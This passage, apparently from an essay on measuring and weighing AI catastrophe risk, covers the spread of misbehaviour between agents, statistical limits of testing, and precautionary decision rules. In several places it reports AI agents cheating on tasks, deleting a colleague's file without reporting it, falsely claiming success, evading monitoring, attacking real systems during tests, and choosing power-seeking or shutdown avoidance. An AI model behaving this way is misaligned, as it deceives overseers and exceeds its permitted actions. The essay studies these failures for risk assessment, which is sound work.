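Saturation limits the spread of behaviour between agents. In the larger simulations in *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026), a malicious instruction reached 60–80% of a group of AI assistants. By that point, most contacts are with assistants that already carry it, so each new case leads to fewer others and R falls. Saturation guarantees that the chain will end, but it offers little protection because most of the group is affected by then.

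Human responses and better safeguards can stop a chain much earlier. In Wu and colleagues' model, stopping misbehaving agents in half the time halves the number of others they reach, so an R of 1.6 would fall to 0.8. Simple warnings can also work well. In one of Vaid's team experiments, a single cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat. The number fell to 12 when an honest agent posted a warning, and to 2 after two warnings.

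Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Mind Viruses*, found a similar threshold for ideas that AI agents pass on to one another. If each meeting has a probability p of passing an idea on, the idea tends to spread when agents meet more than 1/p others, or more than 20 if p is 5%. A brief warning in an agent's standing instructions made the agent almost immune. Harmful ideas spread less well than benign ones, and many ideas became milder or vaguer as agents retold them. The team judged the danger real but limited at present.

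These defences only help if they act quickly enough, much as control rods work only because delayed neutrons slow the chain reaction enough for them to respond. Vaid found that 82% of agents still cheated after a warning if the record already showed a teammate's cheat as accepted. In the July break-in, hundreds of agents joined the attack within about a day, but OpenAI took nearly a week to realize that its agents were responsible. A company that would shut down any misbehaving agent it noticed might expect a reproduction number below 1, but the actual number could be above 1 if it noticed too late. An automatic cut-off would bring the actual number closer to the expected one.

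### Measuring the distance to the threshold

The sceptics and those who fear a runaway disagree about the size of R, which is something researchers can measure. For harms that spread between agents, the simplest method is to trace each case to its source. If R is below 1, the average chain contains 1/(1 − R) cases, so

R = 1 − (number of independent starts / total number of cases)

If investigators traced 100 cheating agents to 80 independent starts, R would be 0.2. A 10% increase in contact between agents would raise R to 0.22, and the average chain would grow from 1.25 cases to 1.28. If the 100 cases came from only 10 starts, R would be 0.9. The same increase in contact would raise R to 0.99, and the average chain would grow from 10 cases to 100. Far below the threshold, small changes have small effects, and a company can reduce harm just as well by preventing the first failure as by reducing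 contact between agents.

Tracing how misbehaviour spreads between agents requires complete records of what each agent read before it misbehaved. It also requires a way to separate copying from common causes, and the clearest test would be to give the same tasks to connected agents and to isolated ones. If both groups misbehave equally often, the agents are failing for a shared reason, whereas if the connected group misbehaves much more often, the behaviour is spreading.

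A developer could also plant a small, harmless deviation in a test system and see how long it took to fade. The number of new cases falls below 1% of its starting level after seven steps at an R of 0.5, but takes more than 450 steps to do so at 0.99. Slow fading would warn of a nearby threshold before any large outbreak, provided the test system resembled the real one. Developers would have to repeat the test whenever they changed the model or the way agents shared work, because Hu and colleagues found values of R both above and below 1 for the same model.

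For AI research, the equivalent test is whether each equal-sized improvement takes less time than the last when computing power and human staff stay fixed. Shrinking intervals would suggest that the feedback loop is above the threshold, and growing intervals that it is below. No company keeps both inputs fixed for long, so researchers would have to estimate how much their growth contributed and subtract it. A modest error in that estimate could put the result on the wrong side of the threshold.

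## Can a small chance of disaster be measured before deployment?

Customers soon use a model far more than its developers tested it before release. Suppose a company runs 10,000 test tasks on a model that will later carry out 10 million tasks for customers. If a fault causes a serious failure once in every million tasks, the company will probably miss it in testing and can then expect about ten serious failures in use.

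If each task fails independently with probability p, the chance of at least one failure in n tasks is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If the chance of failure is one in a million per use, the chance of at least one failure is about 1% in 10,000 tests and 99.995% in 10 million uses. The expected number of failures in those 10 million uses is ten.

Heavy use makes a rare failure almost certain, but the expected loss still rises only in proportion to p, unless failures also become larger or start to trigger one another. Heavy use also requires developers to rule out much smaller failure rates.

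### How many clean tests are enough?

If a model fails with probability p, the chance that it passes n tests in a row is (1 − p)^n. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below p, a developer needs enough clean tests to push that chance below 5%. Taking logarithms gives

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

because ln(0.05) is almost exactly −3, and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Showing that a failure rate is below one in a million takes about 3 million clean tests, or about 4.7 million tests if one of them fails.

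| Clean tests | Failure rates above this are ruled out (95% confidence) | Expected failures in 10 million uses at that rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 | 1 in 3,300 | 3,000 |
| 1 million | 1 in 330,000 | 30 |
| 3 million | 1 in 1 million | 10 |
| 30 million | 1 in 10 million | 1 |

To be confident of no more than one expected failure in 10 million uses, the company needs three times as many tests as uses.

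Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, showed how severe this limit is for software. Aviation's target for critical systems, less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours, sounds extravagant, but it still leaves about a 10% chance of one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. Littlewood and Strigini calculated what an observer with no prior opinion should conclude from a program that has run for t₀ hours without failing. The chance that it runs for another t hours without failing is

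t₀ / (t₀ + t)

so it has an even chance of lasting as long again as it has lasted already. Even odds of a billion trouble-free hours would take a billion hours of clean testing, or about 114,000 years. Counting tasks instead of hours, 10,000 clean tests would give a 0.1% chance of getting through 10 million uses without a failure, and 3 million clean tests would give 23%.

An observer with good reasons to trust the program could be more optimistic, but Littlewood and Strigini found that such reasons are hard to get. A bridge that holds 50 tonnes will also hold 40, so engineers can test it under more weight than it will ever carry. Software usually can't be tested this way, because it fails on particular combinations of inputs that may look ordinary. A company's track record helps only a little. If its last n products all met the standard, and nothing else is known, the chance that the next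 one will is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes out of ten, the next product still has a 1-in-12 chance of falling short.

Fixing faults as they appear also has diminishing returns, because testing tends to find the common ones first. In one command-and-control system, the total testing time grew nearly twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the average time between failures grew less than fourfold. A repair can also introduce a new fault, so testers have to re-establish confidence in the program after each one. AI developers have the same problem, because they often respond to a failure by retraining the model, which can change its behaviour on unrelated tasks.

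Littlewood and Strigini returned to the subject in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011). By then computers were cheap enough to simulate very long tests. With the number of tests no longer the obstacle, it mattered more whether the simulation was realistic and whether the program that marked the results could be trusted. They also explained that the limit on what anyone can show about software depends on the system and the evidence, and rejected the common reading that they had set a fixed one. Reliability requirements had meanwhile grown stricter. The protection system for a proposed British reactor had to fail no more than once in a billion times when called on, a hundred times stricter than the requirement for Sizewell B some 20 years earlier.

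AI developers can run millions of tests, but the rule of three works only if those tests are a random sample of the tasks the model will get. Three million tests of office work without a failure provide little evidence about how an agent would behave with access to a power station. Navaie accepts that no finite set of tests could establish the failure rate of a general-purpose model, because people can ask it to do an effectively unlimited range of things.

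### Forecasting failures too rare to see

A test that records only pass or fail doesn't show how likely a failure is. A model that refuses a dangerous request once might comply on one attempt in 10,000. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use these small probabilities to predict failures that have not yet happened. They estimate how likely each query is to produce the harmful behaviour, either by asking it many times or by computing the probability that the model assigns to a particular harmful answer. Most of the danger usually comes from a few queries, so they study how the highest probability among the queries grows as the number of queries rises.

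Their forecast uses extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the top end of a distribution approaches one of three standard shapes. Jones and colleagues assume one of these, the Gumbel distribution, and fit it to the ten most dangerous queries in the test. If the assumption holds, the logarithm of the worst query's probability shrinks towards zero by the same factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold.

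Suppose the worst of 100 queries produces a harmful answer once in 100 million attempts (10⁻⁸), and the worst of 1,000 does so once in 10,000 (10⁻⁴). The exponent has halved with a tenfold increase in queries. If that pattern continues, the forecast is 10⁻² for the worst of 10,000 queries and 10⁻¹ for the worst of 100,000. A company that asked each of its 1,000 test queries once would almost certainly see no harmful answers, but it could forecast that 100,000 queries would probably include one that produces a harmful answer about a tenth of the time.

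To check the method, the team had a version of Claude write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, all meant to get instructions out of a model. From samples of 100 to 1,000 queries, they forecast how dangerous the worst query would be in sets of 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time. They were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to the whole sample. But the average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been very far off.

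The team also forecast how often a model would choose to seek power, avoid being switched off or copy itself elsewhere, given 100,000 different sets of standing instructions. For the worst instructions, the predicted probability of a bad choice was off by about five percentage points on average. But these were multiple-choice questions, and a model's answers may not match what it does when given real tasks and tools.

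Jones and colleagues never extrapolated by more than a factor of 1,000, and they drew the test queries and the later ones from the same source. In real use the queries change, because attackers adapt after failing and customers find new uses for a model. The method also requires a precise description of the failure in advance, so it can't forecast one that nobody has thought of.

Some failures have no single rate to extrapolate from. In Vaid's experiments on agents that cheat, 70% of agents that had earlier seen a teammate's accepted cheat cheated on a new problem, compared with 32% of those that started from an empty record. An agent's chance of cheating depends on what it has seen, so even millions of tests on isolated agents could give the wrong rate for agents that work together.

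### What tests can measure now

Common misbehaviour is much easier to measure than a small chance of disaster. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026 by the AI security company Gray Swan, includes a test of how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. In one case, an agent asked to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using, and did not report it.

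The differences are large enough for the test to separate the best models from the worst, but the figures are too uncertain to rank those near the top with much confidence. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, scored 4.1%, with a plausible range from 1.2% to 7.8%. Even a rate of 0.8% is 8,000 times that of a one-in-a-million fault.

Researchers can also count failures in real work, which avoids relying on unrealistic tests. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, examined 8,600 coding agent sessions. In about 2% of them, the agent seriously misrepresented its success, for example by declaring a job complete after deleting a test it could not convert. Serious attempts to evade monitoring were about as common. If the study had found no such cases, it could have ruled out only rates above about 1 in 2,900, by the rule of three.

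Even common failures are hard to count consistently. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) notes that one earlier audit of a cybersecurity test found cheating in 0.3% of records and another found it in 3.4% of successful runs, while his own audit found it in 37.1% of successful runs. The audits counted different things, so the gap overstates their disagreement, but the result clearly depends a great deal on what auditors look for and how hard they look. The strictest instructions against cheating cut it from 33.0% to 8.5%, although four models cheated more when instructions were added.

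Cheating also distorts measurements of what models can do. Kouremetis found that models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average but solved only 26.1% without cheating. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found cheating in all its capability tests. Its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* warns that a model may seem to have an ability when it has only exploited a weakness in the test. A careless evaluator could then overestimate a model's skill and overlook its willingness to break rules.

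To estimate the risk of a disaster from these smaller failures, as nuclear analysts do with near misses, a developer would need to know what share of cheats lead to serious harm, and nobody has measured that. If the share were one in 10,000, a cheating rate of 0.8% would mean one serious failure in every 1.25 million tasks. But the share would surely be higher for an agent that runs a hospital's computers than for one that tidies files. Near misses at reactors also gave little warning of Fukushima.

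### When the argument is wrong

Where testing cannot reach, engineers argue from theory. A safety report might conclude that the chance of a catastrophe is one in a billion, but that figure holds only if the report contains no serious mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, write X for the catastrophe and A for the argument being sound, which gives

P(X) = P(X if A is sound) × P(A is sound) + P(X if A is flawed) × P(A is flawed)

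Suppose there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the argument is flawed, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe if it is. The possibility of a flaw then adds a risk of one in a million to the report's one in a billion, so the total risk is about a thousand times the report's figure. The second one-in-a-thousand chance is a guess, as Ord and colleagues admit, but it would have to be below one in a million for the possibility of a flaw to add less risk than the report's figure.

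A one-in-a-thousand chance of a flaw in an argument is not a pessimistic estimate. One analysis that Ord and colleagues cite estimated that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Long arguments are especially prone to error. A safety analysis for an American particle collider had about 30 steps, so even a 1-in-10,000 chance of error at each step would give a 0.3% chance of an error somewhere.

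The Castle Bravo nuclear test shows that experts can make such mistakes even when the stakes are obvious. On 1 March 1954, the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Its designers predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, but it produced 15. They understood the physics, but their model treated lithium-7, one form of the lithium in the bomb, as inert. Neutrons from the explosion broke it apart and produced extra fuel. Rechecking the arithmetic would not have helped, because the model left out this reaction. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the boat's crew died.

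The risk can be low even when the argument for safety is flawed. Five years after the collider began running, the physicist Max Tegmark and the philosopher Nick Bostrom pointed out a gap in its safety argument. The argument relied on the Earth having survived collisions with natural particles for billions of years. But only people on a surviving planet could observe this, even if the planet's survival had been unlikely. After correcting for this, Tegmark and Bostrom still put the risk below one in a trillion a year.

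Possible errors in the underlying argument matter most when a risk estimate is very low. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), a study of how courts should treat experiments with uncertain risks, reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of a chance below 1 in 10⁴⁰ that a black hole at the Large Hadron Collider would destroy the Earth. If the argument behind such a figure has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, 1 in 10⁴⁰ is almost no more reassuring than one in a billion. When an estimate is around 10%, allowing for error could raise or lower it, but usually changes it by a much smaller proportion.

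Critics object that this reasoning would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil is safe. Ord and colleagues reply that there is no plausible way for a pencil to destroy the world, so *not* dropping it is just as likely to cause a disaster. They also apply the reasoning to their own paper. Even if there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and the report's figure is right, the estimated chance of disaster is about one in ten million, still a hundred times the report's figure.

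The best remedy is a second argument that does not share the weaknesses of the first. If two independent arguments each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million, and the extra risk in the example falls back to one in a billion. The safety case for the Large Hadron Collider works roughly like this. Theory predicts that any tiny black hole would evaporate, and if the theory is wrong, the survival of dense stars under bombardment by cosmic rays still shows that such black holes are harmless. An AI company could combine tests of a model's behaviour with limits on what the model can reach. But arguments, like safeguards at a plant, can fail from a common cause. If two sets of reassuring results come from the same faulty test set-up, the second adds little evidence.

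### Tests that reached the real world

In 2026 several AI companies found that they had been wrong about their own tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, from September, describes four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during tests of their hacking ability. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned because the models pursued their tasks recklessly and discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. It found no attempt at concealment in these four cases.

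Stokel-Walker, in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*, reports similar trouble in a British safety evaluation, where agents built on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models took unauthorized actions online.

In terms of Ord and colleagues' formula, the argument for the safety of Anthropic's tests was that a model cannot harm the outside world if it has no connection to it. On that argument, the risk is zero whatever the model does, as long as the connection really is missing. Suppose a company runs 1,000 such tests, the network is misconfigured in 1% of them, and the model attacks an outside system in a fifth of those. The company should then expect two real break-ins. Better measurements of the model's behaviour would not correct the estimate of zero, because the error is in the assumption about the network.

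The false assumption also changed what the tests measured. They were meant to measure how well the models could hack, but they showed how the models behave when told that a real target is imaginary. This matters because criminals may tell them the same thing.

### Estimating what has never happened

Nobody can test for an AI catastrophe by causing one, so estimates of its probability have to come from somewhere else. One approach breaks the catastrophe into a chain of steps, much as an event tree does for a chemical plant, and multiplies their probabilities. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith estimated the chance that AI systems would permanently take power from humanity by 2070. He used six steps, each assuming that the earlier ones had happened:

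| Step | Carlsmith's estimate |
| --- | --- |
| Building AI that can plan and act strategically becomes feasible | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build it | 80% |
| Aligned versions are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive | 40% |
| Some misaligned systems seek power in damaging ways | 65% |
| They go on to disempower nearly all of humanity | 40% |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

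Multiplying Carlsmith's probabilities for each step gives about 5%. Setting out the steps shows readers exactly where they disagree, but small disagreements accumulate. Raising each of the first five figures by ten percentage points gives 12%, and lowering each by ten gives under 2%. Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. An estimate made this way can also be too low because it leaves out other routes to the same disaster, or too high because its author treats a step as likely after imagining it in detail.

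Another approach is to ask experts or practised forecasters for a number directly, as in the pandemic surveys. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster, a generalist with a strong forecasting record, put it at 0.38%. Months of discussion did little to bring the two groups' estimates closer. Surveys can draw on knowledge that no model contains, but they don't show which group is right.

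Chains and surveys can only cover dangers that somebody has already thought of. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) divide possible catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have imagined but not seen, and those that nobody has imagined. They propose that one team write detailed scenarios and a separate team of insurance underwriters estimate the likelihood and cost of each. Decision-makers would then combine the results, and the teams would repeat the process to move more events from the unimagined group to the imagined one.

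The model for this is American terrorism insurance. The government's 2024 request for data from insurers described a car bomb containing 100 pounds of TNT and a stated quantity of radioactive caesium, exploding at 11 in the morning at a particular street corner in Atlanta. It gave the wind speed and the area the caesium would reach. Insurers had to estimate their losses from property damage, interrupted business and injured workers. A scenario this specific is far more useful to an underwriter than a general warning about terrorism.

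Carpenter and colleagues want the two teams to be independent. A writer who also has to defend the probabilities may leave out anything that sounds far-fetched, and someone who has spent weeks on a story may come to think it likely. Carpenter and colleagues expect underwriters to curb excessive pessimism as well as complacency, because a vague fear can seem more probable than a story in which every step has to work.

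The terrorism precedent, however, supports only half of the method. In the Atlanta exercise, insurers had to assume that the bomb had gone off and estimate what it would cost, but not how likely the attack was. For AI, underwriters would have to estimate that probability too, and they would have no better record to work from than anyone else. The method's main contribution is therefore a longer list of dangers and better estimates of their cost. That would still be progress, since Ziosi and colleagues report that most organizations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their AI systems.

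Repeating the process could also suggest how incomplete the list is. Suppose the first 20 scenarios add up to a 0.2% chance of catastrophe per year. If the next 20 add only 0.01%, the teams may have listed nearly everything they can imagine. If the next 20 add another 0.2%, any total they publish then is probably too low.

### Are the estimates good enough for policy?

In their 2024 essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should not base policy on estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe. They consider three ways to justify such an estimate. Insurers estimate the risk of car accidents from records of similar events, but there is no record of AI takeovers. Astronomers can estimate the risk of an asteroid impact from physics and observation, but there is no comparable theory for AI. The third way is personal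 judgment, which they regard as little more than feelings expressed as numbers.

A good forecasting record does not solve this problem, because most questions forecasters answer are about fairly ordinary events, and skill at those may not carry over to extremely rare ones. Testing a forecaster on rare events would take a great many questions. If someone gives each of a set of unrelated disasters a 0.1% chance of happening, the rule of three means that about 300 of them must fail to happen before we can rule out a true rate of 1% with 95% confidence. Nobody will ever be able to check a forecast of human extinction.

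Narayanan and Kapoor also argue, on grounds of legitimacy, that governments owe the people they restrict reasons those people could examine and accept. A number based on an expert's intuition gives them little to examine. This is a strong objection to a law that depends on whether the risk is 1% or 10%.

*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), an essay on risk assessment in public debate, replies that governments often have to decide before anyone has good numbers. It compares AI with the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in 1986 after engineers had warned against launching it in cold weather. The engineers had no large trials to cite either. The essay argues that probabilities in risk management are often imprecise, disputed and based on experts' qualitative judgments. A government that waits for better estimates is also making a choice, because it is acting as though the risk were low enough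 to wait.

*Challenger* is an imperfect comparison, because the engineers knew how the rubber seals in the booster rockets behaved and had seen damage to them after earlier flights. There is much less evidence of that kind for AI takeover. But the reply depends only on a rough estimate being better than none when someone has to decide, not on the two cases being equally well understood.

How much the imprecision matters depends on the decision. Suppose estimates of the chance that an AI system will cause a $100 billion disaster range from 0.1% to 10%, and a safeguard would halve that chance. The safeguard's expected benefit is then between $50 million and $5 billion. If it costs $10 million, it is worth buying whichever estimate is right. If it costs $1 billion, whether it is worth buying depends on the true chance of disaster, which nobody can estimate precisely enough. Narayanan and Kapoor's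 objection is therefore much stronger against expensive restrictions, such as halting the development of new models, than against properly isolating a test network or checking that it is offline.

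## How much weight should a small chance of catastrophe carry?

A government that knew the exact probability of disaster would still need a rule for deciding whether to accept the risk. Two rules applied to the same numbers can lead to opposite decisions, especially when nobody could recover from the loss.

Suppose a government must decide whether to allow an AI system that is certain to bring the world $1 trillion of benefits each year, about 1% of world output of roughly $100 trillion. Each year, the system also has a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe. In the milder version of this example, the catastrophe costs $100 trillion and the world recovers, while in the worse version it kills everyone.

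The simplest rule is to compare expected gains with expected losses. In the milder version, the expected loss is $100 billion a year, a tenth of the benefit, so the government should allow the system. It should still allow it if the chance of catastrophe doubles to 0.2%, and refuse only if the chance is above 1%.

The worse version requires putting a dollar value on human extinction. If each of eight billion lives counts for $2 million, the loss is $16,000 trillion and the expected loss is $16 trillion a year, sixteen times the benefit. The government should then refuse unless the yearly chance is below 1 in 16,000. Counting the lives of future generations would make the limit stricter.

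### When the expected loss has no limit

In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, Weitzman (2009) argues that this kind of calculation fails for some risks. He focuses on climate change but also lists "runaway computer systems" among a few other possible catastrophes.

Weitzman makes the usual assumption that an extra dollar is worth more to people when they are poor. With a common value for risk aversion, a tenfold fall in consumption makes an extra dollar worth 100 times as much. He also assumes that the logarithm of future consumption follows a bell curve. If economists know how wide the curve is, very deep falls are so unlikely that the expected value of an extra future dollar is finite.

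In practice, economists have to estimate the width from limited evidence. Allowing for error in that estimate replaces the bell curve with Student's t, a distribution with a heavier tail. Suppose the evidence leaves a tail in which a 10,000-fold fall in consumption is about 1,000 times less likely than a 100-fold fall. An extra dollar is worth 10,000 times as much after the deeper fall, so the deeper fall adds more to the dollar's expected value despite being rarer. A 100-million-fold fall is about 1,000 times less likely again, but it makes the dollar worth another 100 million times as much. Each step adds more than the last, so the expected value of an extra dollar is infinite. More evidence makes the tail thinner, but no finite amount makes the expected value finite.

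Weitzman calls this result the "dismal theorem". Its two main assumptions are that evidence cannot rule out arbitrarily deep losses and that the value of an extra dollar keeps rising as consumption approaches zero.

He puts a finite limit on what society should give up for safety by setting a floor on consumption, below which civilization ends, and giving civilization a value. If that value is 1,000 times yearly consumption per person, society should give up about 83% of its consumption to avoid a 0.5% chance of civilization ending. If the value is 100 times, the same formula gives 33%.

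The government should forbid the AI system with a 0.1% chance of killing everyone whether civilization is worth 100 or 1,000 times yearly consumption. If the chance were 1 in 50,000, the government should allow the system at the lower value and forbid it at the higher one, and no experiment could determine which value is right.

The economist William Nordhaus thinks the theorem applies to few real decisions. He called its conditions limited in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009) and developed the criticism in a later draft, *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010). The expected loss is infinite only if the tail is very heavy or people are very averse to risk. He also finds it unrealistic to assume that zero consumption is infinitely bad. Under that assumption, the world should spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even when the chance of a collision is 1 in 10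 followed by a million zeros, which nobody would do. He adds that historical collapses in consumption do not appear to have a tail heavy enough for the theorem.

Nordhaus suggests a practical test of whether the extreme tail matters. Suppose engineers write a building code for earthquakes that happen at least once in 100 years, then repeat the analysis for rarer and rarer ones. If the recommended distance from the fault soon stops changing, the extreme tail does not matter much. If the distance keeps growing, the decision depends mainly on the tail. He adds that the tail may be irrelevant to policy when no available policy could prevent the worst outcome.

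Weitzman (2009), in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique*, replies that anyone can remove the infinity by capping the loss or cutting off the tail, but the answer then depends on where they put the cap or cutoff. The figures of 33% and 83% show he is right, though I agree with Nordhaus that this does not justify unlimited spending. The theorem is best taken as a warning that an estimate may depend on an assumption nobody can check.

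How far the warning applies to AI depends on what else people know. Weitzman worries less about asteroids, because astronomers have good data on past collisions, and less about genetically modified crops, because countless mutations have already occurred in nature. Neither kind of evidence exists for advanced AI. The warning's force also depends on whether people can correct a mistake. Weitzman accepts that waiting to learn more would make sense for a pollutant that soon disappears, but about 35% of added carbon dioxide is still in the air after a century. An AI company can switch off a model on its own computers, but it cannot recall one whose weights it has published.

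### Losses that end the game

Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, reject cost-benefit analysis for risks of ruin, meaning a loss after which there is no recovery and no further chance to gain. If an action might cause ruin for society as a whole, they want its supporters to prove with near-certainty that it is safe. They accept cost-benefit analysis for every other risk.

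Under this rule, the government can allow the AI system that might cost $100 trillion but must forbid the one that might kill everyone, however large the yearly benefit. Taleb and colleagues treat the harm from ruin as infinite because it lasts forever. They also argue that if a 1 in 10,000 risk of ruin looks reasonable once, the same reasoning will justify taking it again, and someone who takes it 10,000 times has a 63% chance of ruin.

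As with repeated tests, the chance of surviving n years at a constant yearly risk p is (1 − p)^n.

| Yearly chance of ruin | Survival over 100 years | Survival over 500 years | Average time to ruin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01% | 99% | 95% | 10,000 years |
| 0.1% | 90% | 61% | 1,000 years |
| 0.2% | 82% | 37% | 500 years |
| 1% | 37% | 0.7% | 100 years |

Doubling the yearly risk of extinction from 0.1% to 0.2% halves the time humanity can expect to last, but nobody could notice the difference from a few decades of experience. The effect is in proportion to the change in risk, and it is enormous in absolute terms only because so much is at stake.

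These figures assume that the annual risk never falls. If a risk of 0.1% a year halves every ten years, as safety research improves or a dangerous transition ends, the chance of ruin ever happening is only about 2%. Repetition therefore makes ruin almost certain only if people keep taking the risk and do not reduce it quickly enough. This is a stronger reason to make a risk temporary than to refuse it whatever its benefits.

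Taleb and colleagues apply their principle to harms that spread. They exclude small-scale nuclear energy because an accident does local damage and researchers have studied the risks closely. They include genetically modified crops because the crops can breed with wild plants and people eat them all over the world. By the same criteria, a chatbot that gives bad medical advice would call for ordinary risk management, while an AI agent that could copy itself across the world's computers might fall under the principle.

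In *Kelly Bets On Civilization*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander uses a gambling example to reach a similar conclusion. He imagines a gambler with $1,000 who guesses coin flips correctly 75% of the time and doubles whatever they bet when they win. Betting everything on five flips in a row leaves the gambler with about $7,600 on average, but also a 76% chance of losing it all. Under the Kelly criterion, a rule for sizing repeated bets, the gambler would bet half their current money on each flip, and it would typically grow by about 14% per flip.

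Alexander considers technology an excellent bet overall, and thinks a world with more nuclear power would have been better off even with one or two more Chernobyls. A technology that could destroy the world is different because developing it risks everything at once. If ten technologies each have a 50% chance of going badly and the damage is limited, people recover from the failures and enjoy the successes. If any one failure would kill everyone, the chance of surviving all ten is 1 in 1,024.

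That last figure depends on the assumed odds. With a 0.1% chance of disaster each time, humanity would have a 99% chance of surviving ten such bets. Readers of Astral Codex Ten also objected that the Kelly criterion maximizes expected utility only for someone who values money logarithmically, and that such a person would never accept *any* chance of losing everything. They added that developers can break AI into many smaller bets and stop if the early ones go badly. That works only if people survive the early failures and learn from them, which Yudkowsky and Soares dispute. Alexander himself does not apply his rule to every tiny risk. He thinks the first vaccination carried some minute chance of creating a lethal germ, and he calls a future in which nobody ever tries to build AI "pretty depressing".

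### Precaution against what?

Refusing a technology can be dangerous too. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2002) argues that a strong rule against creating risks is "literally paralyzing", because it forbids regulation, inaction and everything in between. He thinks the rule seems to give guidance only because people notice some dangers and overlook others. They feel losses more than missed gains, trust nature more than new technology, and forget that a ban has side effects.

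Suppose the AI system with a 0.1% yearly chance of killing everyone would also cut the yearly chance of extinction from pandemics and nuclear war from 0.3% to 0.1%. Humanity would then face a total risk of 0.2% a year with the system and 0.3% without it. A rule that forbids any action with a chance of ruin would forbid both using the system and going without it. It is more sensible to compare the total risks, which would favour using the system. We don't know whether real AI would reduce other dangers this much, and it could increase them, for example by helping people make biological weapons.

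In *Laws of Fear*, Sunstein accepts some precaution and proposes a narrow "Anti-Catastrophe Principle" for the most serious risks. When regulators cannot assign probabilities, they could use maximin, which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Maximin favours banning the AI system, because the worst outcome of a ban is losing $1 trillion a year and the worst outcome of approval is extinction.

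But maximin can also give foolish answers. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, imagines a technology that might bring $2 billion a year or lose $10 million, with no known probabilities. A regulator following maximin would ban it to avoid a fairly small loss. Sunstein wants regulators to ask how much worse the worst case is than the other bad outcomes, and what they would give up to avoid it. He draws on the philosopher John Rawls, who thought maximin suited cases where the probabilities are unknown, the worst outcome is intolerable and people care little about the gains they would forgo.

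Sunstein thinks eliminating the worst cases from AI would sacrifice extraordinary gains in money, health and safety, so the last of Rawls's conditions is often not met. The rule fits particular precautions better than a complete ban. Keeping a dangerous test off the internet sacrifices little and removes a very bad outcome, so a regulator could require it without knowing the exact risk.

When harm may be irreversible, *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (Sunstein, 2006) recommends giving something up now to keep the option of preventing it later. A government could apply this to AI by allowing a system for one year on computers that the developer controls and forbidding publication of the weights. It would give up some benefits but keep the ability to stop the system. The option would be worthless, however, if the catastrophe could happen in the first year without warning.

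Even careful writers can misjudge which technologies deserve special caution. Sunstein notes that two once-favourite examples of cases for maximin, genetically modified crops and nuclear power, now look "badly out of date". That history is a reason to demand good evidence before applying maximin to AI, though it does not show that AI is safe.

### Tiny chances of vast losses

If a large enough loss can outweigh any small probability, speculation could determine policy. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calculated in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) that if the Earth could support at least 10^16 future lives, reducing the chance of extinction by one millionth of one percentage point would be worth 100 million lives on average. By this reasoning, someone could invent a danger to those future lives and demand almost any sacrifice to prevent it, because nobody could prove that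 its probability was exactly zero.

When risks are ranked by expected value, a tiny chance of a vast loss can outweigh every other consideration. Philosophers call this problem "Pascal's mugging", after a story in which an unarmed mugger promises Pascal an astronomical reward in return for his wallet. Someone can invent an equally vast danger of not building advanced AI, such as a future plague that only advanced AI could stop. If both losses are infinite, expected value can't rank them.

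One response is to ignore probabilities below some cut-off, say one in a million. A regulator who does this needs to apply the cut-off to the whole activity, not to each test or product, because many negligible risks can add up to a serious one.

Another response is to put a limit on how bad any outcome can be. In the asteroid example, the loss is then finite, so a small enough probability stops mattering. But people still have to choose the limit, which is the problem Weitzman identified.

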